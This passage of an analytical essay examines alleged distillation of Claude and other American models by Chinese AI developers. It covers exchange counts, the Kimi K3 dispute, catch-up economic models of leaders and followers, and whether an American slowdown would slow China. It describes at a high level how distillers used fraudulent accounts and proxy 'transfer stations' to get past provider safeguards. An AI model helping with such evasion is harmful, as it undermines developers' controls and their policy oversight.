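MiniMax accounted for most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges aimed at agentic coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, mainly on reasoning and grading, though some asked for politically safe answers to sensitive questions. Anthropic said it linked the accounts to the companies with high confidence, using IP addresses, request data and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Details in the Moonshot traffic matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

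Interconnects estimates that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens at that stage.

Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's share as negligible. At the same number of tokens per exchange, its 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that DeepSeek used to turn the Qwen models into reasoners. This is compatible with Lambert's view, because a few billion tokens can transform a small model that has never learned to reason but would add much less to a strong reasoning model, which DeepSeek already had.

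The later figures are far larger. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported that Anthropic, in a June letter to two senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to people linked with Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives further counts from Anthropic's September report. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column shows daily averages.

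| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April 22 to June 5 | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

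The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they should not be added. DeepSeek accounted for about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks in July as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, so Lambert's point about the company's small share no longer holds.

These counts are a poor measure of how much the students learned. An exchange can be a short question or a long coding session, and some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. American security agencies say, for example, that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check the company's own software.

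Outsiders can't check the numbers either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives a total of 44.8 million Claude exchanges by four Chinese companies but labels the figures "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". The total uses Anthropic's February and June disclosures and leaves out the much larger September figures.

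### What the accusers and the accused have at stake

Anthropic benefits if people believe that its rivals depend on copying. Chinese open-weight models compete with Claude at lower prices. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute with Alibaba to whether investors in Anthropic's planned share sale can count on it to keep its lead. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, and it argued in a February statement that distillation strengthens the case for them. It reasoned that without the stolen capabilities, Chinese progress would look less like proof that the controls have failed.

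Anthropic's American rivals have made similar accusations. OpenAI told American lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), and Google has described similar activity. The three companies compete with one another, so their agreement is some evidence for the claims. But all three have an interest in weakening Chinese competitors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the government to act, as Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported.

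In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations over the summer as lacking "any actual evidence". It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies, and that many American companies distil Chinese models. DeepSeek had already denied deliberately adding OpenAI's answers to V3's training data.

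The ministry is right that American developers also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 early in the post-training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit the equivalent use of their models. The American example shows that distillation is normal practice, but it does not rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

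### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became sharpest after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within days, the White House accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) alleged in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to train K3.

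Sceptics replied that Moonshot had no time to do so. One expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Fable 5 had been publicly available only since July 1, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

The two-week figure may be too short. eWeek dates the restriction of Fable 5 to June 12, which suggests that some customers could use it before then. Anyone who saved its answers then had about five weeks before K3's release. That is too little time to train a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to adjust a nearly finished one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. The agencies' claim is therefore possible, but Fable 5 seems unlikely to have contributed much.

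Older Claude models could have contributed much more. Moonshot had sent Claude at least 3.4 million prompts by February, and the 23 million exchanges between May and July mostly took place before K3's release. When Moonshot released K2.5 in January, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Lambert explains that student models pick up such phrases when they train on a teacher model's text. K3 is also strong in coding and agentic work, the areas Moonshot asked Claude about, but this is only weak evidence of distillation because reinforcement learning works well in those areas too.

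Other parts of K3 can't have come from Claude's answers, because answers don't reveal a model's internal design. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a design in which three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size memory of the earlier text, instead of comparing each new token with all the earlier ones. Moonshot had tested this idea itself in an experimental model from 2025, where it cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster on very long texts.

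### How much of China's progress it explains

The security agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This evidence shows that the companies value distillation, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would be without it.

The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the release of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may mean later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 would still fall outside the stated period.

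Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, gave senators a more cautious account in April. Toner said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, and that they clearly benefited, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they could follow so closely. Distillation supplies training data, but a developer also needs algorithms and chips, and it can't be used to steal a whole model. Toner also warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. The much larger distillation campaigns of the summer came after this testimony. They strengthen the case that distillation matters but don't establish how much.

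*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from June, comes to a similar view from the technical side. It accepts that a frontier model's outputs give a student an excellent start in reasoning, especially if the student's developer adds them before post-training. But it considers distillation "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress and expects that progress would not slow greatly if distillation stopped. In remarks quoted by Lambert (2026), Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American labs and that its main weaknesses are compute and deployment.

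Some companies probably rely on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers would be hurt most by losing access, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are hard to reconcile with this, unless a large company has more teams that want Claude's answers but could manage without them.

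SCSP concludes that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese companies' own advances from what they gained by distilling. It reads Epoch's chart as showing an American lead of about 26 points in September 2023, three points in January 2025 and nine points in November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before or around the start of the campaigns, which the security agencies date to late 2024 at the latest, and the gap then widened while the campaigns continued. This timing makes it less likely that distillation was the main reason China narrowed the gap. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and without the campaigns the gap might have widened further.

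The evidence supports a several-fold saving on some training, mainly in areas where the distillation campaigns were heaviest, such as agentic coding. It doesn't support the claim that Chinese developers would have little without distillation. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect from Claude by 90 to 99%, which may allow a better test.

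## How spillovers change the value of speed

A follower that copies the leader and also does its own research slows down when the leader does, but by less than a pure copier would. Economists have modelled this kind of catching up since the 1960s. A simple version of their model shows how much the leader's lead grows when it speeds up and shrinks when it slows down.

### A model of catching up

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) used education to explain why some people adopt new techniques sooner than others. American farmers with more schooling could judge a new product from farm journals and official advice, while less educated farmers sensibly waited until it had worked for their friends.

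One of Nelson and Phelps's models assumes a fixed delay between the discovery of a technique and its use, with a shorter delay for more educated users. They thought this unreasonable, because people should adopt a technique faster when they have more to gain from it. In the model they preferred, users close a constant share of the gap between their knowledge and the best available each year, so those further behind improve faster.

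The same idea works for AI developers, whether companies or countries. Suppose the leader's capability *L* rises by *g* points a year on some index. The follower's capability *F* then rises each year by

*h* + *c*(*L* − *F*)

Here *h* is the progress the follower would make with no help from the leader. The catch-up rate *c* is the share of the gap that the follower closes per year by learning from the leader. If *c* is 0.5, a follower 10 points behind gains 5 points a year from the leader on top of *h*. If *c* is 2, it learns at a pace that would close the gap in six months, although the pace drops as the gap narrows.

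Nelson and Phelps had no home-grown term, because their farmers only adopted what others had discovered. (Their *h* stood for education, which determined the catch-up rate.) Their frontier was a body of knowledge that grew by a constant percentage, whereas here it is a rival that gains a constant number of points and can choose to slow down. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) applied the model to countries and added home-grown growth.

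The gap widens by *g* − *h* each year because the leader's research is faster, and learning narrows it by *c* times its size. It stops changing when these two amounts are equal:

steady gap = (*g* − *h*) / *c*

The steady gap is the leader's speed advantage over the follower's own research, divided by the rate at which the follower learns. Dividing it by the leader's speed converts points into years:

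steady lag = (1 − *h*/*g*) / *c*

A follower that only copies has a lag of 1/*c* years, however fast the leader moves. The follower's own research shortens this lag in proportion to its speed relative to the leader's, so a follower that could match a quarter of the leader's speed on its own has a lag a quarter shorter. Both formulas assume that the leader's speed, *g*, is greater than the speed of the follower's own research, *h*. If the leader is slower, the follower eventually overtakes it.

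### Halving the leader's speed

In this illustration, the leader is the United States, which gains 14 points a year, the recent trend on Epoch AI's index. The follower is a Chinese developer 7 points, or six months, behind. The 7-point gap and the values of *h* and *c* are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

The table shows four very different followers that could be in this position, and what happens to each if all American developers together halve their speed to 7 points a year.

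| Home-grown progress *h* | Catch-up rate *c* | Gap after six months | Gap after a year | Eventual gap | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | six months |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | four months |
| 7 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.6 | shrinks towards 0 | shrinks towards 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | follower ahead | follower ahead |

The pure copier in the top row also ends up advancing at 7 points a year, and its lag is still six months. But the gap in points has halved, because the leader now gains half as many points in six months. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR, the length of task that a model can complete. By that rule, the American models could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the Chinese ones could before the slowdown, and 1.6 times as long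 after it.

Whether this matters depends on what the lead is for. A government that wants time to prepare its defences before a rival gets a dangerous capability loses nothing, because the lag is unchanged. But a company whose customers compare the models on sale today relies on the gap in capability, which has halved.

With *h* at 7, the follower's own research matches the slowed leader's, and copying gradually reduces the remaining lead. The follower never overtakes the leader, but it is less than one point behind after two years. With *h* at 14 and no spillovers, the follower catches up in a year and then pulls ahead.

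The leader would find it hard to tell early on which kind of follower it faced. All four followers are still gaining 14 points a year when the slowdown begins, so the gap starts to shrink at the same rate in every row. After six months the four gaps differ by only 1.3 points, less than the uncertainty in a single Epoch score.

The lag is even less useful as a warning. It does not fall during the first six months in any of the four cases, because the follower is still working through levels that the leader passed at full speed. The pure copier's lag rises to nearly eight months before it returns to six. American officials who watched only the lag could conclude after half a year that slowing was harmless, even in the case where China catches up six months later.

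### How long a leader could stop

In this model, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow by no more than their lead is exactly right only for the follower with no spillovers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same law of catching up to work out how long a follower needs to reach a leader that stops completely:

catch-up time = ln(1 + *c* × gap / *h*) / *c*

Starting from the 7-point gap, the follower with *h* at 7 takes about eight months, and the one with *h* at 3.5 takes about 11. Both take longer than six months because they have less left to copy as they get closer, and a follower that only copied would never fully catch up.

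Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers imply that the follower initially gets about 80% of its progress from the leader, but this figure is only as reliable as the scenario's assumptions.

A leader that slows down uses up some of this slack even if it stays ahead. For the follower with *h* at 3.5, the gap settles at 2.3 points after the leader halves its speed. If the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in five and a half months, instead of the 11 it would need without the earlier slowdown. A country that slows its research now therefore has less room for an emergency halt later.

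The follower's own progress can also speed up while the leader waits, because the follower keeps adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. If both countries pause for a year and the follower then secretly resumes, it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. After a two-year pause, it catches up in 5.7 months.

### Doubling the leader's speed

If the American developers instead double their speed to 28 points a year, the gap behind them widens. For the pure copier, it settles at 14 points, 7 more than before, but the lag stays at six months. The gap settles at 16 points and seven months with *h* at 3.5, and at 21 points and nine months with *h* at 7. Without spillovers, it keeps growing by 14 points a year and reaches 77 points after five years.

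Spillovers limit how much lead a developer gains from extra speed. If the leader permanently raises its speed by one point a year, its lead eventually grows by a total of 1/*c* points, where *c* is the catch-up rate. At a catch-up rate of 2, that total is half a point, whereas without spillovers the leader would gain an extra point every year.

A leader that slows by one point a year eventually loses 1/*c* points of lead, so spillovers reduce the loss from slowing down by as much as they reduce the gain from speeding up. This holds only while the leader progresses faster than the follower does through its own research. If the leader slows below that speed, it loses its lead altogether.

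*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings at once. No company can then get ahead of the others, so moving faster no longer helps a company win the commercial prize for being first. Real spillovers are slower and less complete, so speed still brings some commercial reward.

The limit on the lead also depends on the model's assumption that a follower twice as far behind learns twice as fast, which may not hold. Benhabib and Spiegel compared this with a version in which technology becomes harder to adopt when it is far beyond what the follower already uses. In that version, learning can add only a limited amount to the follower's growth, so a fast enough leader pulls away permanently.

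The second version fitted their data better. They studied the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with American growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind the United States. Their evidence is about national economies. Among AI developers, DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests that the best Chinese ones are well above any such threshold. A follower with few chips or experienced researchers may be below it, and speed could then give the leader a lasting advantage over that follower.

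### Does the leader's acceleration help rivals catch up?

Arbel and Tokson make a stronger claim than the model's conclusion. They write that "acceleration by the leader often hastens catch-up by competitors", and that a leader who speeds up may bring its rivals closer instead of widening the gap. They add that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have comparable systems.

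In the model, when the leader doubles its speed, every follower that learns from it also speeds up, eventually to 28 points a year, and reaches any given level of capability sooner. But the gap in capability between the leader and its followers at least doubles, and the followers' lag in time stays the same or grows.

For the gap to shrink, acceleration must also make learning easier or improve the follower's own research. If the leader doubles its speed, a pure copier's catch-up rate, *c*, would have to double from 2 to 4 just to keep the gap at 7 points. With *h* at 7, the rate would have to triple to keep the gap from growing. The lag is easier to shorten because, for a pure copier, any rise in *c* reduces it.

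Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, which can be roughly checked against Epoch's scores. Before o1, the best American model scored 130.0. OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside the preview of o1, scored 136.6. A week later Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.1. That put it 7.6 points behind the frontier, but it would have been within a point if reasoning models had not appeared.

DeepSeek's R1 then scored 139.7 in January 2025, 3 points behind the full o1. The best Chinese score had risen by nearly 11 points in four months, a rate of about 32 points a year. With the values in the example, a follower 7.6 points behind would gain only about 15 points a year. Chinese progress therefore sped up more than a fixed catch-up rate would allow, which fits the view that o1 revealed a cheaper way to make progress.

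But the gap between the best American and Chinese scores was no smaller after R1 than it would have been without reasoning models, and the narrowing did not last. By December 2025 the best American score was 155.1 and the best Chinese score 146.5, a gap of 8.6 points. These scores have errors of a few points, so the small differences may be noise, but the later widening is less likely to be.

The example also depends on what kind of progress the leader makes. Rivals gained from o1 because the method was fairly simple once they knew that it worked. A leader that speeds up by buying more chips gives its rivals no such knowledge, and they still have to find the chips. Acceleration can narrow the gap when it comes from ideas that take much more work to discover than to copy, and Arbel and Tokson's claim is most convincing if it is limited to those ideas.

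### Sudden breakthroughs and secrecy

The single-day jump from 130.0 to 136.6 equaled nearly six months of progress at the later trend. The model spreads such jumps evenly over time, which makes a slowed leader look safer than it is. A follower that makes 3.5 points of progress a year on its own stays 2.3 points behind a leader that has halved its speed. If about two years of that progress arrived at once, as a breakthrough of 6 or 7 points, the follower would immediately take the lead.

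Secrecy makes followers depend more on making such breakthroughs themselves, because they can't refine work they can't see. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation as a mixture of rare leaps and many small refinements. When competitors could see the best solution so far, they set about 2.3 times as many records as they did in the same length of time without that access.

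In AI, secrecy therefore lowers *c* and makes the follower's progress less regular. It may also lower *g*, because the leading American companies learn from one another. If all of them stop publishing, the American frontier as a whole may advance more slowly, so a single company can gain from secrecy in a way that its country does not.

A leader can also delay releasing its models. If followers learn only from released models, a delay of *d* years adds *d* to the steady lag and *g* × *d* points to the steady gap. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay adds about 1.6 points to the gap. At 7 points a year it adds 0.8, so a leader that slows down also gains less from delaying release.

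*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points out that the longer a company can hide its new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rivals respond, and the more tempting it becomes to break a pacing agreement.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The model also assumes the leader's speed is constant, although better AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged this effect noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Developers with more chips can run more copies of their best models as researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

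To see when this would matter, suppose each point of capability adds *r* points a year to a developer's own research speed, for leader and follower alike. The steady gap becomes (*g* − *h*) / (*c* − *r*). With *g* at 14, *h* at 3.5 and *c* at 1.5, an *r* of 0.5 raises the gap from 7 points to 10.5. If *r* exceeds *c*, capability gains accelerate research faster than knowledge spreads, and the gap grows without limit.

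Arbel and Tokson doubt that the feedback will be that strong. They expect diminishing returns from research, and bottlenecks in hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. In their view, a follower would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves. The dispute is over the size of *r*. Spillovers matter here because a high catch-up rate can limit the gap even when the feedback is fairly strong.

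Acceleration also widens the capability gap that each month of lag represents. Gan models a takeoff that lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 15 months to get halfway along the capability scale and three more to finish. A follower three months behind would be just halfway when the leader finished. Even if the lag stayed the same, the capability gap would grow rapidly during this takeoff, whereas it can shrink under pacing.

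### The same gap on different tasks

Measuring AI progress with a single index assumes that every point is equal and that the follower catches up at the same rate on all tasks. *The Task Frontier Race* (2026) argues that copying works much better on forgiving tasks, where a system can detect its mistakes and try again, than on fragile ones, where a mistake does lasting harm.

Its formula shows how large the difference can be. If a system gets each step right with probability *p* and can retry a failed step *k* times, it completes all *n* steps with probability

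[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*+1)]^*n*

If the leader's model gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time and the follower's model 95% of the time, the leader's model finishes the task 82% of the time without retries and the follower's 36%. With one retry per step, those figures rise to almost 100% and 95%.

The follower's model is therefore nearly as useful as the leader's for coding, where tests catch many errors, but much worse for tasks such as setting a drug dose. The retry formula applies only if the system detects its mistakes, so better checking tools could move some tasks from the fragile group to the forgiving one. Until then, the same capability gap is worth much less to an American company that sells coding tools than to one that sells AI for hospitals.

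## Whether followers slow down when the leader does

The leading American developers could slow down together for longer without losing the national lead if Chinese developers slowed down too. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down. The restrictions that American companies and the US government introduced in 2026 provide some evidence, because they took away part of what Chinese developers had been learning from.

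### The argument for slowing without a treaty

mtslive's *America First*, an essay from August 2026, points out that two common views are hard to hold together. The first is that the United States can't slow down without a treaty, because China would overtake it. The second is that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. If they do, an American slowdown should slow them as well. The argument has three steps:

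1. Chinese progress depends on the American models on public sale.
2. If those models improved more slowly, Chinese models would too.
3. American companies could therefore slow down together and keep the national lead without a treaty.

This would avoid the hardest part of most pacing plans, which is reaching a deal with China. Such a deal could take years and might never come, whereas American companies all answer to one government. But mtslive calls the argument speculative and supports its first step mainly with posts on X, including one researcher's rough estimate of what went into Kimi K3. mtslive asks for a proper measure of how much of each new foreign model derives from public American ones.

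Even a good measure of how much followers copy from the leader would not show how much they would slow down if the leader did. A student who copies half of the homework might leave that half blank if there were nobody to copy from, or might do it a day late. Similarly, Moonshot uses Claude when it is available, but it might manage fairly well without new American models.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a December post on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead, "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They are planning for the case in which China refuses a deal and American companies pace themselves anyway.

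### Which American inputs would shrink

tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The US-derived part has five sources, which the table lists with the probable effect of an American slowdown on each.

| Input from the United States | Probable effect of slower American models | What would reduce it directly |
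|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | None | Stricter export enforcement |
| Distillation | Continues at first, then yields less as students absorb what current models can teach | Safeguards, or keeping models off the market |
| Bought practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Little, since vendors can keep selling | Limits on sales |
| Espionage and returning researchers | Fewer new secrets to take | Better security |
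| Help from American models in research work | Continues at the level of current models | Checks on who can use them |

If American developers slowed down, China would clearly get less only from distillation and espionage, and even that would take time. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, leaves current models on sale, so Chinese engineers could keep using them to write and check code. The first step of the argument can therefore be true while the second is only partly true, because much of what China gets from the United States doesn't depend on how fast American models improve.

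tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves the most attention because its effect is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable. Smuggled chips may matter as much, but a slower frontier does nothing about them.

It is harder to estimate how much of the followers' progress is their own. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs have advanced quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Moonshot, for example, built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on four-bit numbers. This is real innovation, but it mainly makes the model much cheaper to run and doesn't show that Moonshot could advance the frontier alone.

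### Why a follower can depend on the leader and still overtake it

A rival that draws on the leading developer's knowledge saves effort, and may be unable to keep up without it. If the leader slows down greatly, the rival can still overtake it.

Chinese developers are in a similar position. In the catch-up model, they gain less from copying as they get closer to the leader, and they overtake it if their own research is faster than the slowed leader's. mtslive infers from China's dependence that its developers might be unable to take over the lead, but heavy copying today is weak evidence for that, because copying takes fewer resources than discovery even for a developer capable of both.

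Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, took first place on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. One leaderboard is a narrow test, and K3 was much further behind in mathematics, but a developer that relied entirely on imitation would rarely come first in anything.

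In January, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of a Chinese company beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less, according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*. But the Qwen head presumably expected the American companies to keep going at full speed.

Followers' own progress could also speed up once they have less to copy. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that China has plenty of experts who could write training data as good as what Western suppliers sell. Its author suspects that Chinese labs distil instead because managing human experts is slow and expensive. If American models stopped improving, the labs would have more reason to pay for that work. They couldn't build up a supply of expert data in a few weeks, but they probably could over a couple of years. The claim that China slows when America does is therefore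 more likely to hold for a slowdown of months than for one of years.

If China took the lead, American companies could learn from the weights and methods that Chinese developers publish. But the Chinese government might stop developers from publishing if it believed China was winning.

### What happened after the crackdown on distillation

The crackdown built up over several months. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes how a technical dispute became a policy matter, with a White House memorandum on April 23, 2026, and cooperation among American developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic had introduced its new safeguards by October. On November 19, a Commerce Department rule also restricted computing power, requiring Chinese companies to get licences before using large clusters of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The threshold is roughly 750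 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

If distillation matters a great deal, the gap should have widened, and on one index it appears to have widened a lot. Qi (2026) notes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?") that no Chinese model is now in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each score 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is twelfth with 47.

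But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that developers can't see in advance. On the old version, the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world. Most of its fall therefore seems to come from the new tests, and some from new American releases. Qi thinks the new version shows a gap that older benchmarks missed. That is plausible, because followers can train for public tests, but if the gap existed before the crackdown, the crackdown didn't cause it.

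The change looks less dramatic on Epoch AI's index. SCSP cites July scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, a gap of 5 points. By mid-November the gap had grown to 12 points, but five of the seven added points came from one model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Just before its release on November 9, the best American score was GPT-6 Astra's 169, 7 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The July scores may also come from a different version of the index. Measured in time, the lag barely changed, from about five months for K3 to six for K3.1 Pro.

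The gap had also been narrowing just before the strictest measures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. Those months overlap with the largest known distillation campaigns. The timing is consistent with distillation helping, although new models take months to build, so some of the work must have started earlier.

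The later widening may have another explanation. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, had said in January, well before the crackdown, that the gap might be growing. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggested in the spring that American companies were extending their lead because they used AI to speed up their own research. If so, the gap would have grown even without new safeguards.

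The safeguards also hadn't stopped distillation by October. Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek model released that month benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). The current scores therefore don't show how well Chinese models would do without distillation.

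### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Reports from inside the Chinese companies are more informative than the scores, though they come from anonymous sources. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. Z.ai delayed it, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

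This comes closest to separating the two effects. The first delay, of a month or two, came partly from lost distillation, and the second would come from lost chips. However, a three-trillion-parameter model can be late for many reasons, and Z.ai would find it less embarrassing to blame American safeguards than a failed training run. That month Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models three or four times its size because of a new design. If so, the company has partly made up for the delay.

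Moonshot worries most about chips. It expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in Indonesia, according to The News International.

The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who said in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and could fall nine months behind if they could no longer use distillation at all. The nine-month figure that Ahmed reported probably comes from this estimate, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

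In the catch-up model, the steady lag is inversely proportional to the catch-up rate. If DeepSeek's steady lag rose from six months to nine, distillation would account for a third of what it learns from the leader. If the lag rose from three months to nine, the share would be two-thirds. Both estimates assume that DeepSeek's own research would continue at the same speed. Neither estimate depends on what that speed is, so they don't show how fast DeepSeek would advance if American models stopped improving. The crackdown tests how much Chinese developers learn from the frontier, but a decision to slow down depends mostly on what they can do on their own.

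The two kinds of restriction are also hard to separate because distillation partly replaces chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways while chip controls tightened. A company short of either chips or distillation relies more on the other, so losing both at once could hurt more than the two separate estimates suggest.

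Comparing progress across subjects might give a clearer test. The distillation campaigns against Claude concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. If losing access to distillation is holding Chinese developers back, they should fall behind faster in those areas than in mathematics, whereas a chip shortage should slow them more evenly. This test would be imperfect too, because training agents also takes a lot of computing.

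### Keeping models back and blocking copies

American companies can also protect their lead by reducing what leaks, without slowing their research. The most direct way is to keep their best models internal or sell them only to chosen customers.

A developer that withholds its best model, however, loses the income from it and has less money for chips. Competition makes this worse, because the developer has to compete using an older model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 was already putting pressure on American companies' prices. Outside researchers also have less chance to find the withheld model's faults, and governments may not know how capable it is.

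mtslive sees holding back public releases as a way for American companies to preserve their lead, because their internal progress need not slow as much. For that reason it does little about automated AI research, the danger that prompted the pacing proposals. If the companies withheld new models from customers and used them at full speed themselves, they would keep their lead but gain no extra time for safety work.

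Amodei's proposed waiting period would delay a new model's use in AI research but not, by itself, the model's sale. Chinese developers could then distil the model, or use it in their own AI research, before its American developer was allowed to use it for research. To slow the frontier without helping followers, the companies would also have to delay the public release of such models or closely control access to them.

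A developer gives up less by blocking distillation than by withholding a model, but blocking only works if every major developer does it. If Anthropic's safeguards work as well as the company says, the reported use of GPT-6 Astra suggests that some distillers moved to OpenAI. Blocking also affects honest customers. SCSP describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests to American models and hide who sent them. It warns that using one doesn't prove that a customer is distilling, so a developer that blocks the whole service will also cut off people using it for ordinary purposes.

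The United States also faces a longer-term disadvantage. Qi observes that American companies are forcing followers to rely more on their own models, data and training methods. The better China becomes at this, the less it will slow down if American companies later do.

### Slowing down to secure research secrets

Neither withholding models nor blocking distillation protects against theft. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argued for slowing down on these grounds in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). Speaking as a private citizen, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year at the current pace.

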